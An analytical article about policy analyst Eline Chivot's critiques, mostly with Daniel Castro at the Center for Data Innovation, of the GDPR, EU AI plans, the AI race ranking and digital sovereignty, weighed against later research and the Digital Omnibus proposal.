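# Eline Chivot's critiques of EU AI regulation at the Center for Data Innovation

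## Who Eline Chivot is and which EU rules she wrote about

Eline Chivot is a policy analyst in Brussels who wrote about European technology policy for the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank with a Brussels office, from November 2018 to December 2020. She argued, often jointly with the Center's director, Daniel Castro, that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its plans to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) would slow the development and use of AI in Europe, causing European firms to fall behind American and Chinese ones. She started a few months after the GDPR took effect, and her last article for the Center appeared four months before the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act.

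### Career

Before she joined the Center, Chivot worked on research projects about defence, security and economic policy at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank. She then moved to DigitalEurope, one of the largest trade associations in Brussels, where she managed relations with representatives of the digital technology industry. *Eline Chivot*, a short biography from the European Leadership Network, lists both posts and her master's degrees from Sciences Po Lille and the University of Lille in political science, economics, management and business administration.

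The Center for Data Innovation dates its announcement of Eline Chivot's appointment to 4 November 2018. She joined as a senior policy analyst to lead the Brussels office. In *Center for Data Innovation Welcomes Eline Chivot to Lead Brussels Office*, by Chivot and Castro, Castro hopes that European policymakers will draw on her expertise as they put new data protection laws into practice, consider taxing and regulating digital platforms, and "flirt with other policies" that would affect Europe's capacity for data-driven innovation.

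Chivot probably left the Center for Data Innovation around the end of 2020. The last item under her name in its archive is a press release of 15 December 2020 attacking two EU proposals on online platforms. By 4 February 2021, another author, Christophe Carugati, was signing the Center's submissions to the EU.

She has stayed in public policy since. A 2022 speaker page from GLOBSEC, a think tank that runs policy conferences, lists her as senior adviser on digital policy at the European People's Party, a centre-right party of more than 70 national parties. In 2023, GLOBSEC added economic affairs to her title and described her as an expert for a European Commission advisory board on innovation-friendly regulation. She later became a policy analyst at the Commission, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Eline Chivot*. She probably moved in 2023 or later, but that biography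 is undated, as is LibertyCon's *Eline Chivot*, which also places the party job in the past.

Besides AI, she wrote for the Center about short-term rentals, cloud computing, disinformation and a French law that bans analytics about judges, and she interviewed technology company founders for a regular series. Most of her policy articles opposed new restrictions, but she did not oppose all regulation. In May 2019 she wrote that new EU rules on electronic evidence could streamline criminal investigations, and in an autumn 2020 article she supported making online platforms verify the identity of their business customers.

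### The Center, ITIF and the question of funding

The Center is an affiliate of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank for science and technology policy in Washington. Castro founded and directs the Center, and he is also ITIF's president, according to his biography in *EU Preparing for the Global AI Race* (Mueller and Castro, 2021). ITIF announced the Brussels programme in November 2015, before Chivot joined, with Paul MacDonnell as its first head (ITIF, 2015).

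The Center for Data Innovation's *Response to the European Commission's Consultation on the European Strategy for Data* (2020) describes the Center's work as promoting "pragmatic public policies" that maximise the benefits of data-driven innovation, and as educating policymakers and the public. The Center does this partly by answering the Commission's consultations. A later submission, on the EU's Data Governance Act, includes the Center's number in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of organisations that seek to influence its policies. Several of Chivot's most relevant works are submissions of this kind, addressed to officials drafting a law and written to change the draft.

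Critics object that industry interests influence such work. *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021), an article on the technology news site The Next Web, makes this objection most bluntly. It presents the Center's warnings about the AI Act as the technology industry's own and tells readers to check the biographies of a think tank's board members before taking its reports at face value. The article targeted a report by Benjamin Mueller that came out seven months after Chivot's last byline, but the same suspicion could easily extend to her because she had come to the Center from a trade association.

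The Center describes itself as part of a non-profit, non-partisan foundation and says it "conducts independent research". This standard description appears in *Gillian Diebold*, ISE Magazine's author page for another of the Center's analysts. It is a general statement, not a reply to The Next Web, and it lists no donors, so it does not show how much of the money comes from technology companies.

Readers can't tell whether an argument is sound from either the objection or the answer. A think tank can be right or wrong about the cost of a rule whether or not it takes industry money. Industry funding is a good reason to look closely at which evidence an author chose and what she left out.

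Mueller's (2021) *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20 per cent. CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank whose economic analysis was the basis for part of that estimate, disputed the calculation for reasons that don't depend on who paid for the report. It argued that the rules would add less cost than Mueller assumed because companies already meet some of the requirements, such as making sure that their systems are accurate. CEPS also found Mueller's definition of high-risk sectors much too broad. That definition took in about 35 per cent of sectors by value, whereas CEPS's own extrapolation assumed that the rules would cover 10 per cent of AI.

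### The EU rules, from the GDPR to the AI Act

The GDPR has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 25 May 2018. It built on a European directive of 1995, and Bommelaer de Leusse and Castex (2018), in *What the European personal data protection model shows us*, trace the right behind it back to a Council of Europe convention of 1981. Three of its provisions matter most for AI:

- Purpose limitation: an organisation that collects data for one stated purpose may not use them for an incompatible one.
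- Data minimisation: an organisation may collect and use only the personal data it needs for that purpose.
- Article 22: this limits decisions about a person that a machine makes alone, when their effects are legal or similarly significant.

Also in 2018, the Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group released a draft of its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in December 2018 and the final text in April 2019. The voluntary guidelines described what an AI system needs to deserve trust and came with an assessment list for organisations to try out.

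In its White Paper of February 2020, the Commission turned from voluntary guidance towards law. It proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk uses of AI and a conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets the legal requirements before it is sold or used. The Commission's two aims were an "ecosystem of excellence", meaning support for research and adoption, and an "ecosystem of trust", meaning regulation. In *Response to the European Commission’s Consultation on the White Paper*, Chivot (2020) objected that the proposed measures would slow the innovation and adoption that the Commission said it wanted.

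Later in 2020, the Commission published a roadmap, or "inception impact assessment", for a legal act "laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence". The Commission uses these assessments to set out a problem and the options for dealing with it, and to invite comments before it drafts anything. The Center published its comments, under Chivot's name, on 10 September.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Pingen (2021), in *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*, connects the proposal directly to the White Paper's second aim, dealing with the risks of AI in certain contexts. The Commission presented it alongside a revised plan for coordinating support for AI, and argued that promoting the technology and addressing its risks belonged together. The European Parliament passed the Act on 13 March 2024 (Zenner 2025, *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends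 on a Scientific Panel*), and the EU completed its adoption later that year.

The Act prohibits some uses of AI, sets requirements for high-risk systems and imposes transparency duties on others. According to the AI Office (2025), the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and protect their systems against attack. The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Negotiators added these during the negotiations, and the plans Chivot criticised in 2019 and 2020 contained nothing like them.

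Chivot has no known public comment on the April 2021 draft. The Center's statement on it came from Mueller, by then a senior policy analyst there. In *The Artificial Intelligence Act Is a Threat to Europe’s Digital Economy*, Mueller (2021) called the draft "a damaging blow" to the goal of making the EU a global leader in AI. The Center's archive also lists Mueller as the author of its June 2021 article on the proposed law and of the July cost estimate. Chivot's documented criticism is of the plans that led to the Act. Much of it is still relevant to the Act, because the Commission kept the White Paper's central idea of binding requirements for high-risk uses, but the €31 billion figure and the Center's other claims about the draft are not hers.

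The Center's case against the GDPR also began before Chivot arrived. In March 2018, two months before the GDPR applied, Wallace and Castro (2018) argued in *The Impact of the EU’s New Data Protection Regulation on AI* that the regulation would put EU firms at a disadvantage against competitors in North America and Asia while doing little to protect consumers. Nick Wallace, then an analyst at the Center, predicted in a May article that Europe would lose the AI race because of the GDPR. Chivot took over this position, and could add evidence from the regulation's first years in force and extend the argument to the ethics guidelines and the planned AI law.

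### Her main works and her overall argument

The list below covers her most important works on AI and data protection. Most of the dates and bylines come from the Center for Data Innovation's archives.

- 1 February 2019: recommendations to the expert group on its draft ethics guidelines (with Castro)
- 5 February 2019: *The EU's "Softball" Approach to Artificial Intelligence Will Lose to China's "Hardball"* (with Castro)
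- 13 May 2019: *The EU Needs to Reform the GDPR to Remain Competitive in the Algorithmic Economy* (with Castro)
- 17 June 2019: *What the Evidence Shows About the Impact of the GDPR After One Year* (with Castro)
- 26 June 2019: a press release on the expert group's policy recommendations
- August 2019: *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, a ranking of China, the EU and the United States (with Castro and Michael McLaughlin)
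- 1 February 2020: *How the EU Should Revise its AI White Paper Before it is Published* (with Castro)
- 1 March 2020: *Initial Lessons Learned From Piloting the EU's AI Ethics Assessment List*
- 14 June 2020: the response to the White Paper
- 10 September 2020: the response to the roadmap for an AI law
- 9 October 2020: *Germany Wants EU to Double Down on Idea That Would Hinder the AI Economy*

These works make one argument in three steps. The first is that AI needs data and freedom to experiment. *The EU Needs to Reform the GDPR to Remain Competitive* (Chivot and Castro 2019) describes an "algorithmic economy", in which a firm's success depends on its ability to use data through AI. The second is that EU rules restrict both. The GDPR limits what firms may do with personal data, and the White Paper's requirements would make some systems pass a check before anyone could use them. The third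 is that Europe will therefore lose to the United States and China. In April 2019, Chivot told the magazine *Fortune* that trying to beat the competition "on ethics rather than on value and accuracy is a losing strategy" (republished in ITIF 2019). She and Castro wanted to reform the GDPR, not abolish it, and granted that it had established "a needed EU-wide privacy framework". The third step needs the most support, because it holds only if regulation matters a great deal compared with everything else that decides where AI firms grow, including investment, skilled workers and the size of the home market.

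## Her argument that the GDPR holds back AI

Chivot and Castro set out their case against the GDPR most fully in the May 2019 report on the algorithmic economy. They argued that the regulation holds back AI by making data scarce, making automated decisions expensive, and, through unclear rules and high fines, making companies more cautious than the law requires. They repeated the argument in a short opinion article for the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals.

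Their example of an automated decision was a loan. A bank that wants a machine learning model to approve or refuse applications for consumer credit needs data to train the model and a way to deal with applicants who object to a refusal. It also has to judge the risk of a fine.

### Limits on collecting and reusing data

Chivot and Castro objected first to purpose limitation and data minimisation, both in Article 5. They argued that a company often can't know in advance which data will prove valuable, because much of the value comes from combining data sets. The bank may hold years of current-account transactions that might predict defaults better than the application form does, but it collected them only to run the accounts. It also can't gather extra information about applicants just in case it proves useful.

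Chivot and Castro's concern is reasonable, because many machine learning systems become more accurate with more data, but they made the law sound stricter than it is. They described consent as a general requirement for processing data, and wrote that companies must obtain it again before they reuse data for something new. Consent is only one of six legal bases in Article 6, as Johnson (2023) points out in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, a review for the US-based National Bureau of Economic Research. The others are a contract, a legal obligation, a person's vital interests, the public interest, and the "legitimate interest" of the organisation. A bank, for example, doesn't need consent to read the salary on an application form, because it needs that figure to decide on the contract. Legitimate interest is the most flexible basis, but a company that relies on it must weigh its own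 interest against the privacy of the people concerned and document the result.

Reuse doesn't always require new consent. Article 6(4) allows it when the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The company has to consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect the person, and whether there are safeguards such as encryption. A bank that tests its fraud detection on old transactions has a good argument that the purposes are compatible. Its argument is weaker if it uses the same transactions to refuse people loans, because the consequences are serious.

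The bank still faces uncertainty, because it must judge compatibility itself and a regulator may disagree years later. It was even controversial whether developers could rely on legitimate interest as the legal basis for training AI, as many did, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), an article on a German AI news site.

Wallace and Castro acknowledged in 2018 that purpose limitation, too, was already in the 1995 directive. The GDPR's bigger change was in enforcement. According to Johnson's review, authorities had enforced some earlier privacy rules so weakly that companies could safely ignore them, and the GDPR's large fines made companies pay attention.

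### Human review and explanations

Chivot and Castro's second objection was to the rules on automated decisions. Under Article 22, they wrote, someone refused a loan by an algorithm can have a human review the decision. The bank must then keep a manual process alongside the automated one, which defeats much of the purpose of automating. They added that review costs more when the model is more sophisticated, because the reviewer needs more time and expertise to understand it.

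Article 22 is narrower than this suggests. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2025) lists three exceptions, which apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. But if the bank relies on a contract or on consent, it must still offer human intervention to applicants who ask for it, and let them give their view and contest the outcome. Wallace and Castro had explained this in 2018, but the 2019 report left it out.

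The cost of human review depends on how many people request it. Suppose the bank's model decides 100,000 applications a year and refuses 30,000, and one in twenty of the refused applicants requests a review. Staff would have to review 1,500 files, which would add expense, but the bank would still keep most of its savings from automation. Chivot and Castro gave no estimate of how often people use the right.

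Human review can also correct mistakes that the model can't detect. The bank's records may show a debt that the applicant has already repaid, or omit a new job. Guidelines from European data protection authorities, which Chivot and Castro quoted, require a reviewer with "the authority and competence to change the decision", since a clerk who always confirms the model's answer doesn't protect the applicant. In 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) argued that Article 22 should remain a prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. Under a prohibition, the bank has to show that an exception applies before it automates the decision, and the applicant doesn't have to object first.

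Anticipating criticism, Chivot and Castro argued that human decisions "can be even more inscrutable and biased" than algorithmic ones. This is a good reason to scrutinise loan officers too, but a weaker reason to remove a check on algorithms, which can repeat the same error across thousands of applications.

Articles 13 to 15 also require companies to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Chivot and Castro argued that companies can't always comply, because even experts don't fully understand how neural networks reach their results. They said companies would therefore give up the most accurate systems for simpler ones they can explain.

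But a bank can usefully explain a loan refusal without explaining its whole neural network. In 2018, before Chivot and Castro's report, the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and two co-authors proposed "counterfactual" explanations. The bank would tell the applicant, for example, that it refused the loan at an income of €30,000 but would have approved it at €45,000. They argued that this helps people understand a decision, contest it, or change the outcome next time. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar idea in February 2025, in a case about a customer who was denied a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that providing a complex formula isn't enough. Counterfactuals don't show whether a model treats people fairly overall, but they weaken the claim that the GDPR and neural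 networks are incompatible.

### Compliance costs and fear of fines

Chivot and Castro's third objection concerned compliance. They cited an estimate that the GDPR would initially cost the world's 500 largest companies $7.8 billion, or about $16 million each. The estimate was extrapolated from a survey and covers all GDPR compliance, not just AI. They also argued that companies would avoid even lawful uses of data because they couldn't predict how regulators would interpret the rules. The bank in the example might keep its old scoring method because its lawyers can't rule out a fine.

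The GDPR's maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of global annual turnover, whichever is higher. Actual fines have usually been far smaller. Johnson cites a public tracker that listed 1,279 fines by September 2022, most of them for €10,000 or less, while the seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google. Companies couldn't have known this in 2019, and a cautious lawyer may look at the maximum anyway. Demirer and colleagues, whose study Johnson reviews, provide some evidence that companies did cut back. In their second year under the GDPR, European companies stored 26 per cent less data on Microsoft's cloud service, relative to American ones, and did 15 per cent less computing there. This doesn't show how much of the reduction was overcaution, and using less personal data is also one of the GDPR's aims.

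### The five reforms

Chivot and Castro proposed five changes to the GDPR:

- **Public-interest processing:** National governments can already exempt some uses of data in the public interest, but only in their own countries. An independent EU body would authorise such uses across the Union, in areas such as health care, education and the environment.
- **Reuse of low-risk data:** A company could use data it already holds for a new purpose if this posed only minimal risk to people and it didn't transfer the data to another organisation.
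- **No special burden on automated decisions:** The EU would remove the broad right to human review. Any duties of transparency or oversight would depend on how serious a decision is, not on whether a human or an algorithm makes it.
- **Basic explanations:** A company would describe in general terms how its system works and what data it uses. The bank could tell applicants that it looks at income, debts and repayment history, without giving the reasons for a particular refusal.
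- **Proportional fines:** Fines would reflect the harm done and how far the company was to blame.

Most of these ideas came from ten recommendations Wallace and Castro had made in 2018. The newer version was sometimes more cautious. Wallace and Castro would have allowed reuse unless it posed a "significant risk", whereas Chivot and Castro required the risk to be minimal.

The last proposal is already partly in the law. Article 83 requires regulators to consider the damage people suffered and whether the violation was intentional or negligent. Chivot and Castro wanted fines tied more closely to these factors, so that a company wouldn't face a very large fine for, say, an incomplete explanation that hurt nobody.

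Chivot and Castro maintained that their reforms would not undercut fundamental rights. This is plausible for loan applicants, because they gave a right to appeal credit decisions as an example of a rule that could apply to both humans and algorithms. An applicant refused by a loan officer might even gain protection. But people affected by other important decisions would lose a right they have now, and would get a replacement only if lawmakers wrote one. Chivot and Castro partly acknowledged this when they wrote that policymakers must choose which rights and values to prioritise, and that research into a cure for a rare childhood illness is also an ethical goal. That position is defensible, but it means accepting a trade-off, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody's rights would suffer.

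### The June 2019 evidence

A month later, Chivot's *What the Evidence Shows About the Impact of the GDPR*, again written with Castro, collected figures on the regulation's first year. Its ten headings are all negative, from "drains company resources" to "fails to increase trust among users". The evidence under them varies greatly in quality.

The best evidence is a study of venture capital by the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman. They found 26.1 per cent fewer monthly deals with EU technology companies after the GDPR took effect, and 33.8 per cent less money raised per deal. They compared the change in Europe with the change in the United States over the same period, so these figures measure how far Europe fell behind the American trend. The pattern is also consistent with the GDPR being the cause. Deals fell by 30.7 per cent for ventures that depended more on data and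 by 15.5 per cent for those that depended less on it, and companies up to three years old suffered more than slightly older ones.

Johnson notes that investors can move money between continents. If the GDPR led some to invest in American companies instead of European ones, the study's comparison exaggerates the European loss. The figures also cover less than a year, and they cover technology companies in general, so they don't show what happened to AI companies specifically.

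Chivot and Castro's two papers give different upper limits for the number of jobs lost. The May report says up to 39,000, citing a *Forbes* article from November 2018. The June paper says up to about 30,000 a year, citing a column that Jia, Jin and Wagman published in January 2019. The June figure is better because it comes directly from the researchers, but it is still a calculation of how lower investment in young companies could affect employment, rather than a count of actual losses.

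Much of the remaining evidence comes from surveys of businesses. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asked companies about obstacles to developing new technologies. The share that named data protection as the main obstacle rose from 45 per cent in 2017 to 63 per cent in 2018 and 74 per cent in 2019. The GDPR did not yet apply in 2017, although companies were already preparing for it. The increase shows that companies were growing more frustrated, but not how many projects they abandoned or whether those projects would have succeeded without the regulation.

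The advertising figures measure behaviour, but only between April and July 2018. Over that period, smaller advertising vendors lost between 18 and 31 per cent of their reach in the EU, while Google's tracking code appeared on slightly more websites. This supports the claim that the GDPR helped large companies at the expense of small ones. However, several later studies in Johnson's review found that websites' use of outside vendors or their cookies returned to its earlier level within months.

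Chivot and Castro also reported that 1,129 American news sites, including the *Chicago Tribune*, were still blocking European visitors in March 2019. This clearly hurt European readers, but it is weak evidence about AI. The publishers decided that European visitors weren't worth the expense of compliance, which is a different situation from that of a bank that wants to train a model on its own customers' data.

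They also cite a survey of data protection professionals in which 56 per cent of those at organisations subject to the GDPR said their organisations were far from compliance or would never comply. If so, the first year can't show what full compliance would cost, which complicates the argument. It could cost more than these figures suggest, or companies could find it manageable once they had adapted.

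The paper lists the GDPR's costs without weighing them against gains in privacy. Those gains are hard to measure, but in a study that Johnson discusses, Sobolewski and Paliński surveyed Polish university students and estimated that four of the GDPR's rights were worth €6.50 per person per month. That figure is debatable, especially since students may not be typical, but a fair assessment of the regulation needs some estimate of what people gain from it.

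### What later research found

Later research supports much of what Chivot and Castro wrote about business. Johnson concludes that the GDPR raised costs and reduced profits, and that it hurt competition because smaller companies suffered more and the market for data vendors became more concentrated. In British sectors that attracted more attention from the data protection authority, 12 per cent fewer companies entered the market and 13 per cent more left, relative to other sectors. Johnson finds the evidence on innovation more mixed, though several studies suggest that the GDPR constrained innovation that relies on data.

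The size of the effect also depends on the industry. Johnson describes a study of nearly 267,000 European and American companies in which Koski and Valmari found no statistically significant effect on profit margins overall, but a 1.9 per cent reduction in data-intensive sectors such as banking and communications. AI companies are often data-intensive too, so the average for all companies probably understates the effect on them.

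Johnson warns that all such estimates are difficult to make. The GDPR applied across the EU at once, and many foreign companies changed their practices too, so it is hard to find a comparison group that the law didn't affect. Many of the studies were still working papers in 2023.

None of this shows that reforming the GDPR would make Europe competitive in AI. ECIPE's *Band-Aids on Bureaucracy*, an article from a Brussels think tank that favours open markets, accepts that the regulation raised costs and reduced data-driven innovation. But it argues that reform would achieve little unless the EU also removed barriers between its national markets for services. A French start-up selling AI legal services in Germany, for example, would still have to satisfy Germany's separate rules on legal work.

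### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) has aims similar to Chivot and Castro's, including lower compliance costs and more use of data for AI. It similarly promises that the changes would "preserve the same standard for protections of fundamental rights". There is no sign that the Commission got these ideas from Chivot. It refers to the 2024 reports on the EU economy by Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta, and to its own consultations.

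The closest match is on data. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the proposal would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems, subject to safeguards and a right to object. The bank would have firmer grounds for training its credit model without consent, but it would still have to weigh its interest against its customers' interests. Chivot and Castro's proposal was broader in that it covered low-risk reuse for any purpose, not just AI.

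The Commission proposed a smaller change to the rules on automated decisions than Chivot and Castro, who wanted to abolish the general right to human review. According to Gibson Dunn's account of the draft, the Commission wanted to clarify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier for a bank to automate its lending. A first compromise draft in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop even this change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

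The proposal has no close equivalent to the other three reforms. The Parliament's summary of the main changes includes no EU body to authorise public-interest uses and no new limits on fines. The proposal would excuse companies from some privacy notices when people probably already know who is using their data and why, but these notices are different from explanations of refused loans. In a joint statement, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) supported simpler information duties but asked for clarifications, so that people could still get relevant information when they need it.

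The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. According to KIberblick, they kept the Commission's idea of legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI and added that people can object to any use of their personal data for AI, whatever the legal basis. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data. The privacy group noyb still sees "massive loopholes for AI" in the text and calls this "digital expropriation" in the title of its *AI* article.

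None of these GDPR changes is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that the Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The Council, Parliament and Commission can negotiate a final text only after that.

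## The AI race and digital sovereignty

Chivot's warning that Europe would lose to the United States and China rests on the claims that Europe was behind in AI and that regulation was a major reason. Her main evidence that Europe was behind is a Center for Data Innovation paper she wrote with Castro and Michael McLaughlin, a research analyst at the Center. *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, published in August 2019, placed the EU third. Over the following year she also attacked digital sovereignty, the aim of making Europe less dependent on foreign technology, data services and suppliers, because she thought it would leave Europe further behind.

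### The 2019 ranking

The authors divided 100 points among six categories. Each category contains several indicators, worth two to five points each, depending on how important the authors considered them. For most indicators, each region received a share of the points equal to its share of the three regions' total.

Their example was supercomputers. Of the world's 500 fastest machines in 2019, China had 219, the United States 116 and the EU 92. China had 51 per cent of the three regions' total, the United States 27 per cent and the EU 22 per cent. If the indicator is worth two points, those shares give China about 1.0 point, the United States 0.5 and the EU 0.4. The United States was ahead of China on a second indicator, the machines' combined computing power.

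| Category | Points available | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 15 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Research | 15 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Development (investment, companies, patents) | 25 | 14.9 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Adoption | 10 | 1.0 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Data | 25 | 8.1 | 11.6 | 5.4 |
| Hardware | 10 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | 100 | 44.2 | 32.3 | 23.5 |
| **Total, adjusted for workforce** | 100 | 58.2 | 17.5 | 24.3 |

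China's lead over the EU depends on China's size. The lead came almost entirely from data and adoption, and the paper measured adoption by multiplying the percentage of firms using AI by the size of the labour force. This is also why the EU scored slightly higher than the United States on adoption, although a smaller percentage of its firms used AI. When the paper adjusted all the figures for workforce size, the EU moved up to second place and the American lead grew.

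The authors concluded that Europe was good at AI research but bad at turning it into business. The EU had an estimated 43,064 AI researchers, compared with 28,536 in the United States and 18,232 in China. But its AI companies raised only about $2.8 billion in venture capital and private equity in 2017 and 2018, while American companies raised $16.9 billion and Chinese companies $13.5 billion. European companies made more deals than Chinese ones, 660 to 390, but the average deal was worth about $4 million in the EU and $35 million in China. About 18 per cent of EU firms had adopted AI, compared with 22 per cent of American firms and 32 per cent of Chinese firms.

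Most of the recommendations for the EU therefore concerned people, money and scale. The authors proposed visas for start-up founders, and grants of €1 million a year for five years to about 100 leading academics, to keep them in European universities. They wanted the Commission to fund fewer individual research projects and more university centres with industry backing. To help companies grow, they asked the EU to override national digital rules and to accept that digital businesses need to be large. They also called for changes to the GDPR, because they thought European businesses couldn't otherwise use AI to its full potential.

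### What the ranking shows about regulation

The authors scored regulation directly in one indicator, "regulatory barriers", in the data category. They gave China three points, the United States two and the EU one, because they judged that China restricted the collection and use of data least and the EU most. This was their opinion, which they supported by citing the GDPR's limits on reusing data, the less restrictive American mix of federal and state laws, and a Chinese privacy standard that was strict on paper but not legally enforceable.

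They also pointed out that the three regions rank in the same order on data without this indicator. No indicator was worth more than five points, so this one explains at most about one point of the EU's 20.7-point overall gap with the United States.

Regulation could still have hurt Europe indirectly, for example by discouraging investors. But the ranking can't show this, because much of its data is too old. Two of its three researcher counts end in 2017, and the GDPR applied for only about seven of the 24 months that the funding figures cover. Investment in European AI start-ups nearly tripled between 2016 and 2018, although it remained far below American and Chinese levels. The venture capital study by Jia, Jin and Wagman is better evidence of the GDPR's effect.

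The authors offered several other explanations for Europe's position. European start-ups lacked large later-stage investments. Only 1 per cent of their deals in 2018 were Series C rounds, which fund more established companies, compared with 5 per cent in the United States and 6 per cent in China. Fragmented markets and competition rules made it harder for digital companies to grow. American industry recruited 1,283 AI academics from abroad between 1998 and 2017, while European industry recruited 834. Some of these problems involve regulation, but changing the GDPR would not fix them.

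The EU's strength in talent also depended partly on the United Kingdom, which left the Union in January 2020. The authors estimated that the EU had 5,787 of the world's top AI researchers, measured by how much they published and how often others cited their work, while the United States had 5,158. Without the 1,177 in the UK, the EU would have had fewer than the United States.

VentureBeat, an American technology news site, gave the report's absolute scores and wrote that the EU might face the greatest challenges of the three, but it left out the adjusted scores that put the EU ahead of China. It also quoted Chivot, who saw a "clear disconnect" between Europe's AI talent and its development and adoption of the technology.

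The Center updated the ranking in January 2021, after Chivot's last article there. Castro and McLaughlin (2021) found in the new edition of *Who Is Winning the AI Race* that the United States still had a substantial lead, China had narrowed the gap in some important areas, and the EU was falling further behind. They gave regulation more emphasis than before and predicted that the EU would probably stay behind both rivals unless it made significant changes, particularly to its regulatory system.

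Hardware was one of Europe's weakest categories in 2019 and is still a problem. According to The Next Web's *Europe's cloud dependency is a political risk, not just a technical one*, American companies such as Nvidia and AMD supply the chips in European supercomputers, and large foreign providers dominate access to cloud infrastructure. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity by 2033, but the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, calls the plan "precarious". The dispute over digital sovereignty is largely about whether this dependence is dangerous and what it would cost to reduce it.

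### Connections, not walls

On 19 February 2020, the Commission published a data strategy alongside its White Paper on AI. Chivot responded the same day in *EU Should Be Building Connections, Not Walls*, writing that the EU had "the right goal but the wrong tactics". She welcomed the plans to open up valuable data sets, teach digital skills and improve data security. But she objected to the proposed "European data spaces", in which organisations would share data under common technical and legal rules. The spaces would cover areas including health care, manufacturing and finance, according to *Europe's Data Strategy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

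Chivot argued that the plan reinforced data localisation (forcing companies to store and process data domestically) and would shut out foreign cloud providers. She thought Europe would gain more from working with allies such as the United States, Canada and Japan than from "isolation and independence".

In May 2020, she expanded on this in the Center for Data Innovation's response to the data strategy. She wrote that localisation makes cloud services more expensive and forces companies to pay for storage in several countries. Localisation also doesn't make data safer, she argued, because security depends on how a company stores and transmits data, and foreign providers must obey EU law anyway. She called the planned European cloud a "mercantilist, protectionist project".

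These are good arguments against localisation, but it is less clear that the Commission was proposing it. Her section on the subject quotes the EU commissioner Thierry Breton as saying that Europeans' data "should be handled in Europe", but it quotes no part of the strategy that would require this. She had better evidence for protectionism in the plans to subsidise a federation of European cloud providers and to use public purchasing to build up data processing capacity in Europe.

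Her most detailed criticism of a specific project was of Gaia-X, a planned European cloud network. Fortune (2019) reported that Germany was leading the push for it, with French support, because it was tired of its businesses depending on Google, Microsoft and Amazon. In *EU Is More Than A Decade Late*, Chivot (2019) argued that Gaia-X was unlikely to be cheaper or better than the services companies already used. Amazon had started more than ten years earlier, and Europe had a poor record of trying to catch up. France had backed Quaero and Germany had backed Theseus as search engines to rival Google, and France had lost millions on two cloud companies, Numergy and Cloudwatt. She wanted Europe to invest in fields where it was already strong, such as AI tools that predict when industrial machines will need repairs.

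Events have partly supported her. Meyer (2021) reported in *Germany's 'sovereign cloud' is coming* that Google was to provide a German "sovereign cloud" due to launch in 2022. *European ambitions captured by American clouds* (2026), a journal article on Gaia-X, reports that the project brought in the dominant foreign cloud companies whose power it was meant to contest. *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness* (2025), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, criticises Gaia-X for pursuing sovereignty at the expense of growth.

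Chivot wrongly expected Gaia-X to be an attempt to copy Amazon's cloud service. Musiani, in *Gaia-X*, describes it as a network of separate providers linked by open standards. Such a network can be useful without beating Amazon, because common standards can help customers move their data between providers.

Her reassurances about privacy were weaker. She cited Privacy Shield, an agreement that let companies transfer personal data from the EU to the United States, as a safeguard for Europeans. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in July 2020 because American surveillance law didn't give Europeans sufficient protection. Chivot couldn't have known the court would do this, but the risk was visible because it had already rejected the previous agreement, Safe Harbour, in 2015.

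She also played down the CLOUD Act, an American law on access to data held by technology companies, because providers can challenge the government's requests. CEPA, a Washington think tank, confirms that requests face legal challenges, but notes that the law lets the American government seek data US cloud companies store anywhere in the world. The right to challenge a request is useful, but an American court makes the final decision. Encryption, her other safeguard, protects customers well only if the provider doesn't hold the key.

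### The case for digital sovereignty

The best argument for digital sovereignty is about power more than privacy. A country that depends on foreign companies for essential technology is vulnerable if those companies, or their governments, restrict access or change the terms. European companies may find American cloud services cheaper and better, but no single company has much reason to consider the risk to Europe as a whole when choosing a supplier. The essay collection *Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (Hobbs, 2020) warned that Europe could become a battleground between the United States and China unless it developed its own digital capabilities.

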